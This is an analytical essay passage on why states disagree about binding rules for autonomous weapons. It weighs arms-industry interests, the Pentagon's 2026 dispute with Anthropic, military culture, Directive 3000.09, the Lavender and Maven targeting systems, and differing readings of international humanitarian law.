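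If established arms companies were steering American policy, it would probably look more like the Senate's bill than Hegseth's request. Their existing products, including missiles, did far better in Congress than the drones, though the armed forces want those missiles too. The Pentagon was prepared to spend less on such products. *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said in June that the Pentagon would buy fewer expensive weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones if reconciliation failed.

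Newer firms have more direct access to the Pentagon. Hegseth used the September speech to launch Project Meridian, which will advise on the future of war and the technology it requires. Its directors include Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, a founder of the weapons company Anduril, whose products rely heavily on autonomy. Both men will be advising a customer of their companies on what to buy. Their advice can reinforce American opposition to a binding treaty but cannot have created it, because the United States had opposed one for years before either man had this role.

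"Autonomous" in a Pentagon budget can cover a drone that a soldier steers by radio, a boat that follows a programmed route, or a gun that shoots down drones, so none of these budgets measures how far the United States will let machines choose targets.

### Turkey, Israel and South Korea

Turkey's best-known candidate for an autonomous weapon is the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter with an explosive charge, made by the state-owned company STM. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces loyal to Libya's Tripoli government had used such drones against retreating troops the year before. The panel wrote that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find". It did not establish that a drone had chosen a victim by itself. STM's chief executive replied that a Kargu could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button.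 Creutz notes that governments and manufacturers seem unwilling to say whether such cases count as fully autonomous attacks. Manufacturers have commercial reasons not to say, since autonomy attracts some buyers and alarms others.

Most of Turkey's drone income comes from drones controlled by human crews. Baykar has sold its Bayraktar TB2 to more than thirty countries and earned about $1.8 billion from exports in 2024, a quarter of all Turkish defence exports that year. A crew on the ground flies the TB2 and approves its strikes, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not affect those sales. Baykar's chairman, Selçuk Bayraktar, is President Erdoğan's son-in-law, which gives the company unusual access to power. Turkey nevertheless abstained on the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and has made no clear commitment on a treaty. It would be expected to be among the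 loudest opponents of new rules if this kind of access decided national positions.

Israel sold a record $14.8 billion of arms in 2024, nearly half of it missiles, rockets and air defences. Several governments want to exclude air defences from any new rules, so a treaty might affect only a small part of Israel's trade. Its loitering munitions are most at risk of restriction. Israel Aerospace Industries sold the radar-hunting Harpy to countries including China, India, South Korea and Turkey, and later sold a successor, the Harop, which an operator can guide.

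In one case Israel put its relations with Washington ahead of its arms industry. In about 2004 China sent its Harpy drones back to Israel for work that the United States suspected was an upgrade. The Pentagon objected and suspended some military cooperation. Israel returned the drones without the upgrade and tightened its controls on arms exports. The dispute happened long before the CCW debate, and giving up one contract is a smaller loss than giving up a class of weapon. But it fits Israel's later voting, since Israel began voting against the UN resolutions only when the United States did.

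South Korea's arms exports have grown quickly, but mostly in weapons that nobody proposes to ban. In 2022, a record year, its firms signed contracts worth about $17 billion, the largest of them with Poland for tanks, howitzers and light combat aircraft. The South Korean firm DoDAAM has also sold an automated gun turret, the Super aEgis II, in the Middle East. One of its engineers told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire automatically, but that every customer had asked for safeguards because they worried the gun might make a mistake. DoDAAM then changed the gun so that a person has to authorise firing.

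Arms importers disagree about a treaty on autonomous weapons, as exporters do. The Philippines, which has bought surveillance drones from Israel and warships and light combat aircraft from South Korea, wants a mandate to negotiate one. So does Pakistan, which gets most of its imported arms from China. India, Poland and Estonia also import many of their weapons, but they opposed a binding treaty in 2025. Importing weapons does not determine a country's position, because an importer can still want autonomous weapons and find a seller.

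### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the supplier wanted more limits than the government did, the reverse of what is usually assumed about arms suppliers. The Pentagon was using the company's Claude models on classified networks under contracts that barred the two disputed uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. American law does not forbid fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 allows for them, so the new wording would have removed the company's restriction on them.

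Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. It refused on 26 February. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026) quoted the company as saying the Pentagon's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on either use.

Anthropic objected to using today's AI in fully autonomous weapons, but not to autonomous weapons in principle. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that today's most capable AI models are not reliable enough to run such weapons, and that the safeguards the weapons would need do not exist. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and allowed that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. Anthropic had offered to work with the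 Pentagon on reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in Pentagon systems a "supply chain risk", and three days later officials ordered its removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the reasons given in court. Michael, the chief technology officer, had written that Anthropic could change how its models behave. He also said that an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding and said it could not switch Claude off remotely.

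Anthropic sued, and two courts reached different results under different laws. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation and President Trump's government-wide ban on the company's products (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Lin's ruling lets the Pentagon choose another supplier but not punish a company for refusing its terms.

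On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also took seriously the possibility that overly constrained models could shut down during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not yet decided by 20 November, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree.

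Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, so it did not refuse for the sake of Pentagon revenue. Its other customers and its staff may value a reputation for caution. Most of its customers are civilian, which is unusual for a military supplier, and a company that sells only drones could less easily walk away. The case is therefore weak evidence of what a typical arms manufacturer wants.

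The Anthropic case shows how a government can shape its own industry. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. If the Pentagon keeps only the suppliers that accept its terms, those suppliers will agree with it about autonomy, and an outsider could easily conclude from that agreement that the firms had written the policy.

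### Exporters that accept binding rules

If export income drove governments to oppose a treaty, most of the largest arms exporters should oppose one. According to SIPRI, these were the ten largest from 2020 to 2024.

| Exporter | Share of world arms exports, % | Position on binding rules for autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 43 | Opposes |
| France | 9.6 | Accepts a partial ban, legal form open |
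| Russia | 7.8 | Opposes |
| China | 5.9 | Supports a very narrow ban in principle |
| Germany | 5.6 | Supports a partial ban |
| Italy | 4.8 | Accepts a partial ban, legal form open |
| United Kingdom | 3.6 | Opposes |
| Israel | 3.1 | Opposes |
| Spain | 3.0 | Called for a binding instrument with other Ibero-American states |
| South Korea | 2.2 | Opposes |

Five of the ten exporters oppose binding rules. Leaving out the United States, the exporters open to such rules sold about 29 per cent of the world's arms, and those opposed sold about 17 per cent. SIPRI counts all major weapons, including tanks and warships, so these shares are a poor measure of what each country could earn from autonomous ones. Even so, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that countries oppose rules simply to protect their arms industries. A statistical comparison of many more states also found that trade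 potential does not predict positions.

Arms industries could still influence what a government proposes to ban. The German company Helsing announced in 2025 that it would build 6,000 strike drones for Ukraine, and it says people stay in control of critical decisions. The partial ban Germany supports would not stop Helsing's sales. Norway, a smaller exporter, also supports negotiations. The Norwegian firm Kongsberg sells a missile that recognises a ship by comparing its heat image with stored images. If a person has chosen the ship and the time of attack, the missile falls outside the GGE's definition.

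Either these governments drafted their proposals with their own firms' products in mind, or the firms designed weapons that their governments would find acceptable. DoDAAM, for example, adapted to its customers by adding a safeguard. Government records of meetings with manufacturers could show which explanation is right, but few are public.

A government that accepted a ban on a weapon its own firms were selling would be better evidence against the industrial explanation, and this has happened with other kinds of weapons. Italy was one of the world's main exporters of anti-personnel mines before it outlawed their production in 1997. Spain signed the treaty banning cluster munitions in 2008, although a Spanish company, Instalaza, had been making and exporting them. Instalaza asked the government for about €40 million in compensation. Spain stayed in the treaty even after Pedro Morenés, a former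 member of Instalaza's board, became defence minister at the end of 2011.

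## Military culture and doctrine

A government considering limits on a weapon usually asks its armed forces how much they want it. Their answer may depend on military culture, meaning a force's settled beliefs about who should give orders, how much initiative subordinates should take and what a commander can trust. Doctrine turns some of these beliefs into written rules. If culture explains the dispute over autonomous weapons, forces used to delegating decisions to people might also delegate them to machines, and their governments might more strongly resist a treaty limiting these weapons.

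An army's practice of delegating decisions to subordinates does not clearly predict that it will accept autonomous weapons. The American, British and German armies teach mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them choose the means. An officer trained this way may find it natural to give a weapon a goal and let it find the target. But mission command works because subordinates understand the purpose of an order well enough to depart from the plan when circumstances change. A munition that matches radar signals against a list cannot do that, so the same officer has good grounds for distrusting it.

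Centralised armed forces could also favour or resist machine autonomy. Since about 2015 the Chinese armed forces have used the slogan "five incapables" to describe commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand orders from above, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study for the Center for a New American Security, suggested that such doubts about its commanders could draw China's military towards automated decisions. But the Communist Party puts its control of the armed forces above almost everything else, which may make it wary of weapons that nobody can control once they lose their radio link.

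| Command culture | Reason to welcome autonomous weapons | Reason to distrust them |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates to subordinates | Commanders already set goals and let others choose the means | Trust depends on shared training and judgment, which a machine lacks |
| Keeps decisions at the top | A machine follows its instructions and needs no initiative | Headquarters cannot supervise a machine it cannot reach |

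Military culture could still affect how much a government would lose by accepting a ban. In the earlier example of a great power facing a leaky ban, the weapons were worth 10 to the state, and it opposed the ban because p × h + r was only 7. If its officers insisted on approving every attack, the weapons might be worth only 6, and the state would support the ban.

Historians have better evidence that culture affects how armed forces think about new weapons than that it affects how much they delegate to machines. Dima Adamsky's *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010) compares how three countries responded to precision-guided weapons. Soviet officers developed a theory of how the weapons would change warfare before their own industry could build many. The United States built them first but took about a decade to recognise how much they changed warfare. Israel used them successfully in 1982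 and developed a theory only later.

### Directive 3000.09

The United States has published the most detailed rules on autonomy of any major military power. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version and requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. A commander can also exercise judgment before launch, by choosing the area, time and kind of target. The defence website War on the Rocks has published an argument for dropping the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" for this reason. "Loop" implies continuous supervision, which even many ordinary weapons lack once fired.

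Whether a weapon is classed as autonomous depends largely on what counts as selecting a target. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. A missile that an operator sends at a column of tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, even if it chooses which tank to hit. The same missile is autonomous if the operator sends it to look for any tank of a particular model.

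Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before development and again before the armed forces receive them.

| Weapon and use | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that steers itself into a vehicle its pilot has marked | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
| Phalanx in automatic mode, defending a crewed ship under a sailor's supervision | Autonomous, supervised | Not required |
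| Gun that selects and shoots at people approaching a base, under a guard's supervision | Autonomous, supervised | Required |
| Harpy, searching for any radar that matches its library | Autonomous | Required |
| Software that proposes targets to an officer | Outside the directive | Not required |
| Landmine | Outside the directive | Not required |

Phalanx falls under an exemption for supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against fast or mass attacks. The exemption covers only weapons that target equipment ("materiel"), so a gun that selects people needs the review. Another exemption covers supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and another covers weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some electronic jammers.

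The reviewers must check that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will otherwise stop or request an operator's input. They also consider the risk to people and objects that are not targets, whether test plans account for enemy countermeasures, and whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does not work as intended. A substantial change to its software, targets or surroundings requires a new review. The directive still allows some risk, because it defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives".

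The deputy defense secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since passed a section on notification of these waivers, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

Michael Horowitz, then the official responsible for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, told reporters in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. Lawfare describes the directive as an extra level of scrutiny on top of the normal procedure for buying weapons.

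People outside the Pentagon cannot tell how strict its review of autonomous weapons is, because they cannot see whether it has rejected dangerous weapons or approved everything. Shortly before the 2023 revision, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review (FedScoop, *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*). Later that year, officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been or would be reviewed (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

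### The revisions of 2023 and 2026

Officials presented the 2023 version as a modest update. Garamone (2023) said in an official news story, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the core was unchanged. The new version added the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, a working group to support the reviewers and the exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the original, went through the changes line by line in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023).

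Accounts differ on why the Pentagon revised the directive. Horowitz said at the time that it did so to meet a bureaucratic deadline, because the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. A former official whose office did the rewriting later gave more substantial reasons in War on the Rocks. Campaigners had read the 2012 text as a sign that the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside the department believed it banned autonomous weapons. The war in Ukraine had also shown how useful AI-enabled weapons could be against an enemy that jams radio links.

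The next revision of Directive 3000.09 has a more openly military purpose. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. The aim was to keep pace with AI, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum, which replaced a Biden-era one, as a shift in priority from caution to speed of adoption.

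The 90 days ran out on 3 September. Public reporting up to early December does not mention a finished text, although the Pentagon could have completed one without announcing it. The 2023 wording is therefore the latest public version, and officers may no longer follow it.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the danger to American and allied troops if it shortened testing, sped up delivery or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. He also objected to the compressed timetable (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). He based his argument mainly on the safety of American and allied troops, which probably carries more weight in the Pentagon than a humanitarian appeal would.

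The Senate Armed Services Committee, which has a Republican majority, took a middle course. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee's draft defence bill, completed on 10 June, would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specify in more detail what that standard requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to keep records of how the weapon selected its targets, along with a register of failures and near misses. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft relies on the department's independent testing office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

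Experts also disagree about what a new directive should cover. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons, because the decision to strike increasingly takes place there. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that an update would be enough and that people routinely confuse the existing categories. The CSIS proposal would bring systems such as Maven under the senior review once they could act without an operator.

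### What other countries' texts require

No other major military power has published anything as detailed. The closest equivalents differ in status as well as wording, and some are statements to diplomats that may have little influence on officers.

| Country | Text | Phrase for the human role | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Judgment before launch can be enough |
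| Britain | *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) | "context-appropriate human involvement" | Live supervision, or limits set in advance |
| France | Joint proposal with Germany and others; ethics committee opinion (2021) | "human control and a responsible chain of command" | Commanders set the framework and the weapon cannot change it |
| China | Working paper for the CCW (2022) | "always under human control" | People can suspend the weapon at any time |
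| Russia | Armed forces' concept on AI (2022); UN reply (2024) | "human control", possibly through an "upper-level control system" | Each state decides |

In 2011, the British defence ministry's definition required an autonomous system to understand "higher level intent and direction", according to Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* Almost no machine could meet this definition, so Britain could promise never to build such weapons without giving up any weapon it already had. The 2022 policy dropped this approach and focused on the human role. In 2023, a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon, but the government refused.

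The French defence ministry's ethics committee rejected "fully" autonomous weapons but accepted, under conditions, weapons with some autonomy. The committee considers a weapon fully autonomous if it can change its own operating rules beyond the framework its commanders set and attack without any assessment by them. This distinction puts responsibility on the commander, as mission command does, and allows the machine considerable freedom inside the framework.

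Under Russia's concept, people are responsible for using weapons with AI, but the armed forces decide how those people exercise control. China's phrase, which sounds the strictest, comes from a paper written for negotiators. The Chinese military's own manuals are mostly secret, and in its published strategy it expects "intelligentised" warfare, in which algorithms and automation play a much larger part.

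The radar-hunting munition Harpy shows how much these phrases allow. Their wording differs much more than what the armed forces may do. An American commander could use a weapon like Harpy after a senior review. A British commander could do so if the limits on area, time and target were narrow enough. Under the French committee's definition, Harpy is not fully autonomous because it cannot change its list of radars. Russia would let the weapon's owner decide. China's paper leaves Harpy between its acceptable and unacceptable categories.

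### How air defence lowered the standard

If written rules permit so much, the accepted level of human control may come mainly from what armed forces do every day. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Norms* (2022), Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, political scientists at the University of Southern Denmark, define norms as standards of appropriate conduct and argue that military practice can create them without any treaty or public debate. Their example is the armed drone. No treaty changed the rules on killing suspected militants outside a battlefield, but after some states acquired drones and used them repeatedly, they came to treat such killings as acceptable.

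Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023), in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, apply the argument to air defence, where automation began during the Second World War. Engineers describe a target by properties a sensor can measure, such as its radar signature, weight or sound. A broader description misses fewer real targets but includes more things that are not targets. Engineers therefore decide which mistakes are acceptable long before any attack, and often nobody discloses that decision.

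Designers also decide what the operator will do. In many air-defence systems, the operator watches a screen and has a short time to veto the machine's proposed action. According to Bode and colleagues, this has made the operator's job both smaller and more complicated. To have meaningful control, operators would need to understand how the system reaches its decisions, know enough about the situation outside, and be able to question its output. The researchers found that operators generally cannot meet these conditions. As armed forces keep using such systems, a reduced human role becomes normal, although no government has announced it as a standard.

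Military training can lead crews to trust automated weapons too much. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado after classifying it as an enemy missile, killing both crew members. Ten days later another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy fighter and killed its pilot. The Patriot crews were able to intervene, but they had very little time, and their training had encouraged them to trust the software.

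Accidents of this kind support the claim that supervision can be weak, but they are less useful as evidence for the more important claim, that air defence has lowered the standard for other weapons. Directive 3000.09 is evidence against that claim, since it treats supervised air defence as a special case and requires senior approval for weapons that find and attack vehicles or people with the same autonomy. But an exemption added in 2023 for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles extended this special treatment to places with no people to protect, which is the kind of gradual change Bode and colleagues describe.

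The 2023 article also compares the United States, China and Russia. All three have invested in weapons with more autonomy and have been sceptical of global regulation, although their diplomats justify this differently. The article concludes that what these countries build and test has made agreement in the GGE less likely, and that other states may have to lead a process outside the CCW.

A comparison of the three armed forces weakens a cultural explanation of the dispute, because they have very different command traditions but have moved in a similar direction. The evidence does not show that each has gone equally far, because governments publish little about how operators use their weapons.

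### Lavender

Israel has published no equivalent of the American directive, so the best evidence about its standards comes from accounts of what its forces do. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published the journalist Yuval Abraham's account of a system called Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The software scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

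According to the officers, the army approved Lavender's lists for wide use about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found the software right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 of them were not militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, and called the human role little more than "a stamp of approval".

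The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true. The military may have required independent checks that some officers, under pressure, cut to a few seconds. Anonymous sources may also have described the worst practice they saw, and outsiders cannot tell how common it was.

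The officers said a person approved every strike, and if so, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon. But a person who spends 20 seconds on each name and has no time to look at the evidence meets none of the conditions for control that Bode and colleagues set out for air defence.

Culture does not explain the change well. The same officers said that in earlier wars the army used individual targeting only against senior enemy commanders, and staff examined each case at length. After the Hamas attack, the army's commanders extended the practice to junior fighters and demanded more targets. The sense of danger and the political pressure on them had changed within weeks, which an army's beliefs about trust and initiative do not normally do.

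### Maven and the strike on Minab

The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and the software company Palantir later built it into a wider targeting system. The system combines data from many sources on one map and helps staff pass targets to the units that will strike them. Emelia Probasco reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study for Georgetown University, that an American corps using Maven needed about 20 people for targeting work that had taken some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 2024 an operator told Bloomberg that Maven let one person sign off on 80 targets an hour instead of 30, which leaves 45 seconds for each target.

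In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it a more secure place in the budget, according to CSIS. By then the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reported that Maven had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. That average does not show how long reviewers spent on each target, because many people work on targets at the same time and planners had probably prepared a large part of the list before the war.

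One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, which are different failures. If the file on the building was out of date, a careful analyst working without software could have made the same mistake. If people ignored warnings, they already had the information they needed. Only too much reliance on AI would mean that someone accepted a machine's proposal that a reasonable check would have rejected.

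The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Public evidence does not show whether Maven proposed the building as a target or only displayed one that people had already chosen. It also does not show what the person who approved the strike saw or how long the check took. The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, but outsiders cannot check that either.

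The strike has still affected the argument in Washington. Oliverio (2026) reported on a hearing there in September in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. A system that produces targets faster than staff can verify them will eventually lead to mistakes even if everyone follows procedure, so the critics' concern does not depend on what happened at Minab.

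Directive 3000.09 would not have prevented such mistakes, since its rules and senior reviews apply to weapons and Maven is not one. The military's targeting doctrine matters more. In June, *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a summary of Western reports by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, described a revision of the American doctrine. Under current rules people begin an action, but the new text reportedly allows for a later move to systems in which AI begins it under human control. The summary is weak evidence of the exact wording because it is second-hand and Russian state media have an interest in making American plans sound alarming.

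### Whether doctrine follows the weapons

A military's culture can lead it to adopt a doctrine that its country's circumstances do not require. In *Imagining War* (1997), Elizabeth Kier examined the French army after parliament cut military service to one year in 1928. French officers believed that men with so little training could fight only from prepared defences, so they wrote a defensive doctrine, although other armies had expected soldiers with short service to attack.

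The history of Directive 3000.09 mostly suggests that the weapons came before the policy. The Phalanx had been in service for 32 years when the Pentagon issued the first version, and the exemption for ship defence describes it almost exactly. The Pentagon added the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles as it was preparing to buy many more of them. NSPM-11 went further by ordering regular rewrites to match what AI can do.

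Between 2012 and the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, many people in the Pentagon wrongly believed that the directive banned such weapons. Officers in that period were apparently more cautious than their own rules required. Culture is one possible explanation, but the technology may not have been ready, or programme managers may not have wanted to be the first to face an unfamiliar review.

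Armed services in the same country also differ, so it is hard to treat "American military culture" as a single cause. The US Navy has long trusted automatic guns. In 2013 it landed an experimental uncrewed jet, the X-47B, on an aircraft carrier, but three years later it changed the planned successor from a strike aircraft to a refuelling tanker. Critics blamed pilots who did not want to lose their main job to a machine, although cost and range also mattered. Soldiers disagree too. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) starts from a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, when Ramos served in a US Army Ranger platoon, and uses the experience of human error to argue for human judgment.

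Comparing countries provides little evidence that military culture explains their treaty positions. Germany, which developed mission command in the nineteenth century, supports a partial ban, while Britain and the United States teach a similar style of command and oppose binding rules. Russia and China both have centralised forces, but Russia rejects a treaty while China supports a narrow one.

The war in Ukraine also contradicts common assumptions about which militaries adopt autonomous machines and how. According to CSIS, Russia set aside its twenty-year-old effort to link all its forces through a single command network and adopted simpler drone software that grew out of front-line units' needs. CSIS criticises the American military, which prides itself on initiative, for designing such software from the top down. It also considers Russia the closest to a fully autonomous drone, and attributes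 this partly to weaker ethical and regulatory limits. Jamming and heavy losses are at least as likely an explanation, since Ukraine has moved in the same direction with very different politics.

Armed forces can also try to change their own culture. Vincent reported that the November memo on the Autonomous Warfare Command ordered that the American services be given guidance on robotics career fields. Officers who earn promotions through their work with uncrewed weapons will probably trust them more than fighter pilots do, and within a decade or two people may mistake those officers' views for a long-standing American military tradition.

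## Legal tradition and humanitarian diplomacy

Much of the argument in Geneva is about what international humanitarian law (IHL) already requires, so a country's legal tradition may shape its position. One possible explanation is that governments read IHL differently, and some sincerely see no gap for a treaty to fill. Another is that a few governments have a tradition of banning weapons on humanitarian grounds and see autonomous weapons as the next case. These explanations are separate because a government can think the law already covers the worst weapons and still want a ban. In the UN Secretary-General's 2024 report, for example, Ireland said IHL already forbids weapons that cannot comply with it, but still asked for binding rules.

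### The argument that existing law is enough

The United States made this argument most fully in its 2024 submission to the UN. It started from a point that the whole GGE had accepted in 2019, that the duties in IHL bind states and people, not machines. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual concludes from this that "the law of war does not require weapons to make legal determinations". The radar-hunting munition Harpy therefore does not need to be able to recognize civilians, but the officer who launches it needs good grounds to expect that whatever it hits will be a lawful target and that civilian harm will not be excessive.

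In 2023 the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and Britain proposed draft articles on when an officer may rely on a machine to select targets. Under the draft, the officer must act in good faith and with due diligence. Whether the reliance is lawful may depend on how well the machine is likely to perform, what the alternatives are and how urgent the situation is. All three factors make it easy to justify a ship's gun firing at incoming missiles. A drone searching for army trucks near a town would be much harder to justify, because a pilot could usually check each truck first. On this reading, existing law already separates accepted uses from alarming ones without a new treaty.

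The United States also relies on state practice, citing decades of uncontroversial use of air-defence systems such as the Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Israel argued that no rule of international law requires human control over weapons, and that control is "not an end in and of itself". The American submission distinguished control from judgment. An operator who approves each strike by reflexively pressing a button controls the weapon but exercises hardly any judgment. Israeli officers described something close to this when they discussed Lavender.

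The United States sees no gap in accountability, because a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and individuals remain responsible for their own violations. A weapon that automatically records its operation could even make an investigation easier.

Existing practice gives only limited support for using autonomous weapons in new ways. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), armed forces generally use these weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and an operator supervises almost all of the weapons. Decades of such use show that these particular practices are widely accepted, but they are little evidence that a drone that hunts vehicles in a city would be acceptable. In March 2026, the ICRC (2026) warned that armed forces were loosening limits on where and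 against what they use autonomous weapons, which could erode the protection that IHL gives.

### Judging an attack in advance

The ICRC agrees that the law binds people but draws the opposite conclusion. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. Before activating the weapon, the user therefore has to judge every strike it might make over the whole area and period in which it operates.

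Autonomy affects distinction, the duty to attack only fighters and military objects. Some objects, such as tanks and warships, are military by nature. Others become lawful targets only through their location, purpose or use. A civilian truck that an army requisitions to carry soldiers is a lawful target while it does so, and stops being one when the army hands it back. A weapon that recognises that type of truck by its shape cannot detect whether the army is using it, and fleeing civilians may be driving the same model.

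People are harder still, because a soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds by surrendering or being wounded. To a sensor, someone laying down a rifle may look much like someone raising one. Governments also disagree about what a white flag means. France and Belgium interpret it as surrender, while the United States and Canada interpret it as a wish to negotiate.

Proportionality requires a commander to compare the expected harm to civilians with the military advantage of an attack. Suppose a force launches a munition that will attack any one of ten identical radars. Nine stand in open country and the tenth is next to a clinic. An attack on any of the nine is probably lawful. Whether an attack on the tenth is lawful depends on whether there are patients in the clinic and how much that radar matters at the time, which may be very little if the rest of the network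 has already been destroyed. A commander who cannot know which radar the munition will attack has to be satisfied that an attack on any of the ten would be lawful, or keep the munition away from the clinic.

IHL also requires attackers to take precautions, including doing everything feasible to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The ICRC argues that instructions given in advance are not enough. If a slower weapon would let someone intervene and so reduce civilian harm, the law may require the attacker to use it.

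Accountability is a separate problem. War crimes usually require intent or knowledge, and a commander who activated a tested weapon in good faith may have had neither. New Zealand told the UN that IHL depends on holding people to account and would suffer if autonomy weakened that accountability. In March 2026 the GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said that some governments want new rules to bridge what they see as accountability gaps (Al-Monitor 2026). However, an ordinary missile that malfunctions can also kill civilians without anyone being guilty of a crime. The accountability objection is therefore strong only if autonomous weapons make such cases much more common.

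Both sides agree that people must judge an attack before they launch it. The ICRC thinks they can do so only under strict limits on the weapon's targets, area, duration and number of strikes, and only where there are no civilians. It believes that many of these limits already follow from existing law. In its 2024 submission to the UN, it explained that it still wants a treaty because existing rules "do not hold all the answers" and states disagree about which limits those rules imply.

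The Netherlands similarly told the UN that because people exercise less judgment over these weapons, "it is necessary to specify these existing international norms". The United States also wants to spell out how the law applies, but without binding rules, at least until governments have found a gap in existing law. The practical question is whether each armed force's own lawyers should decide what the general rules mean for a particular machine, or a common text should bind them all.

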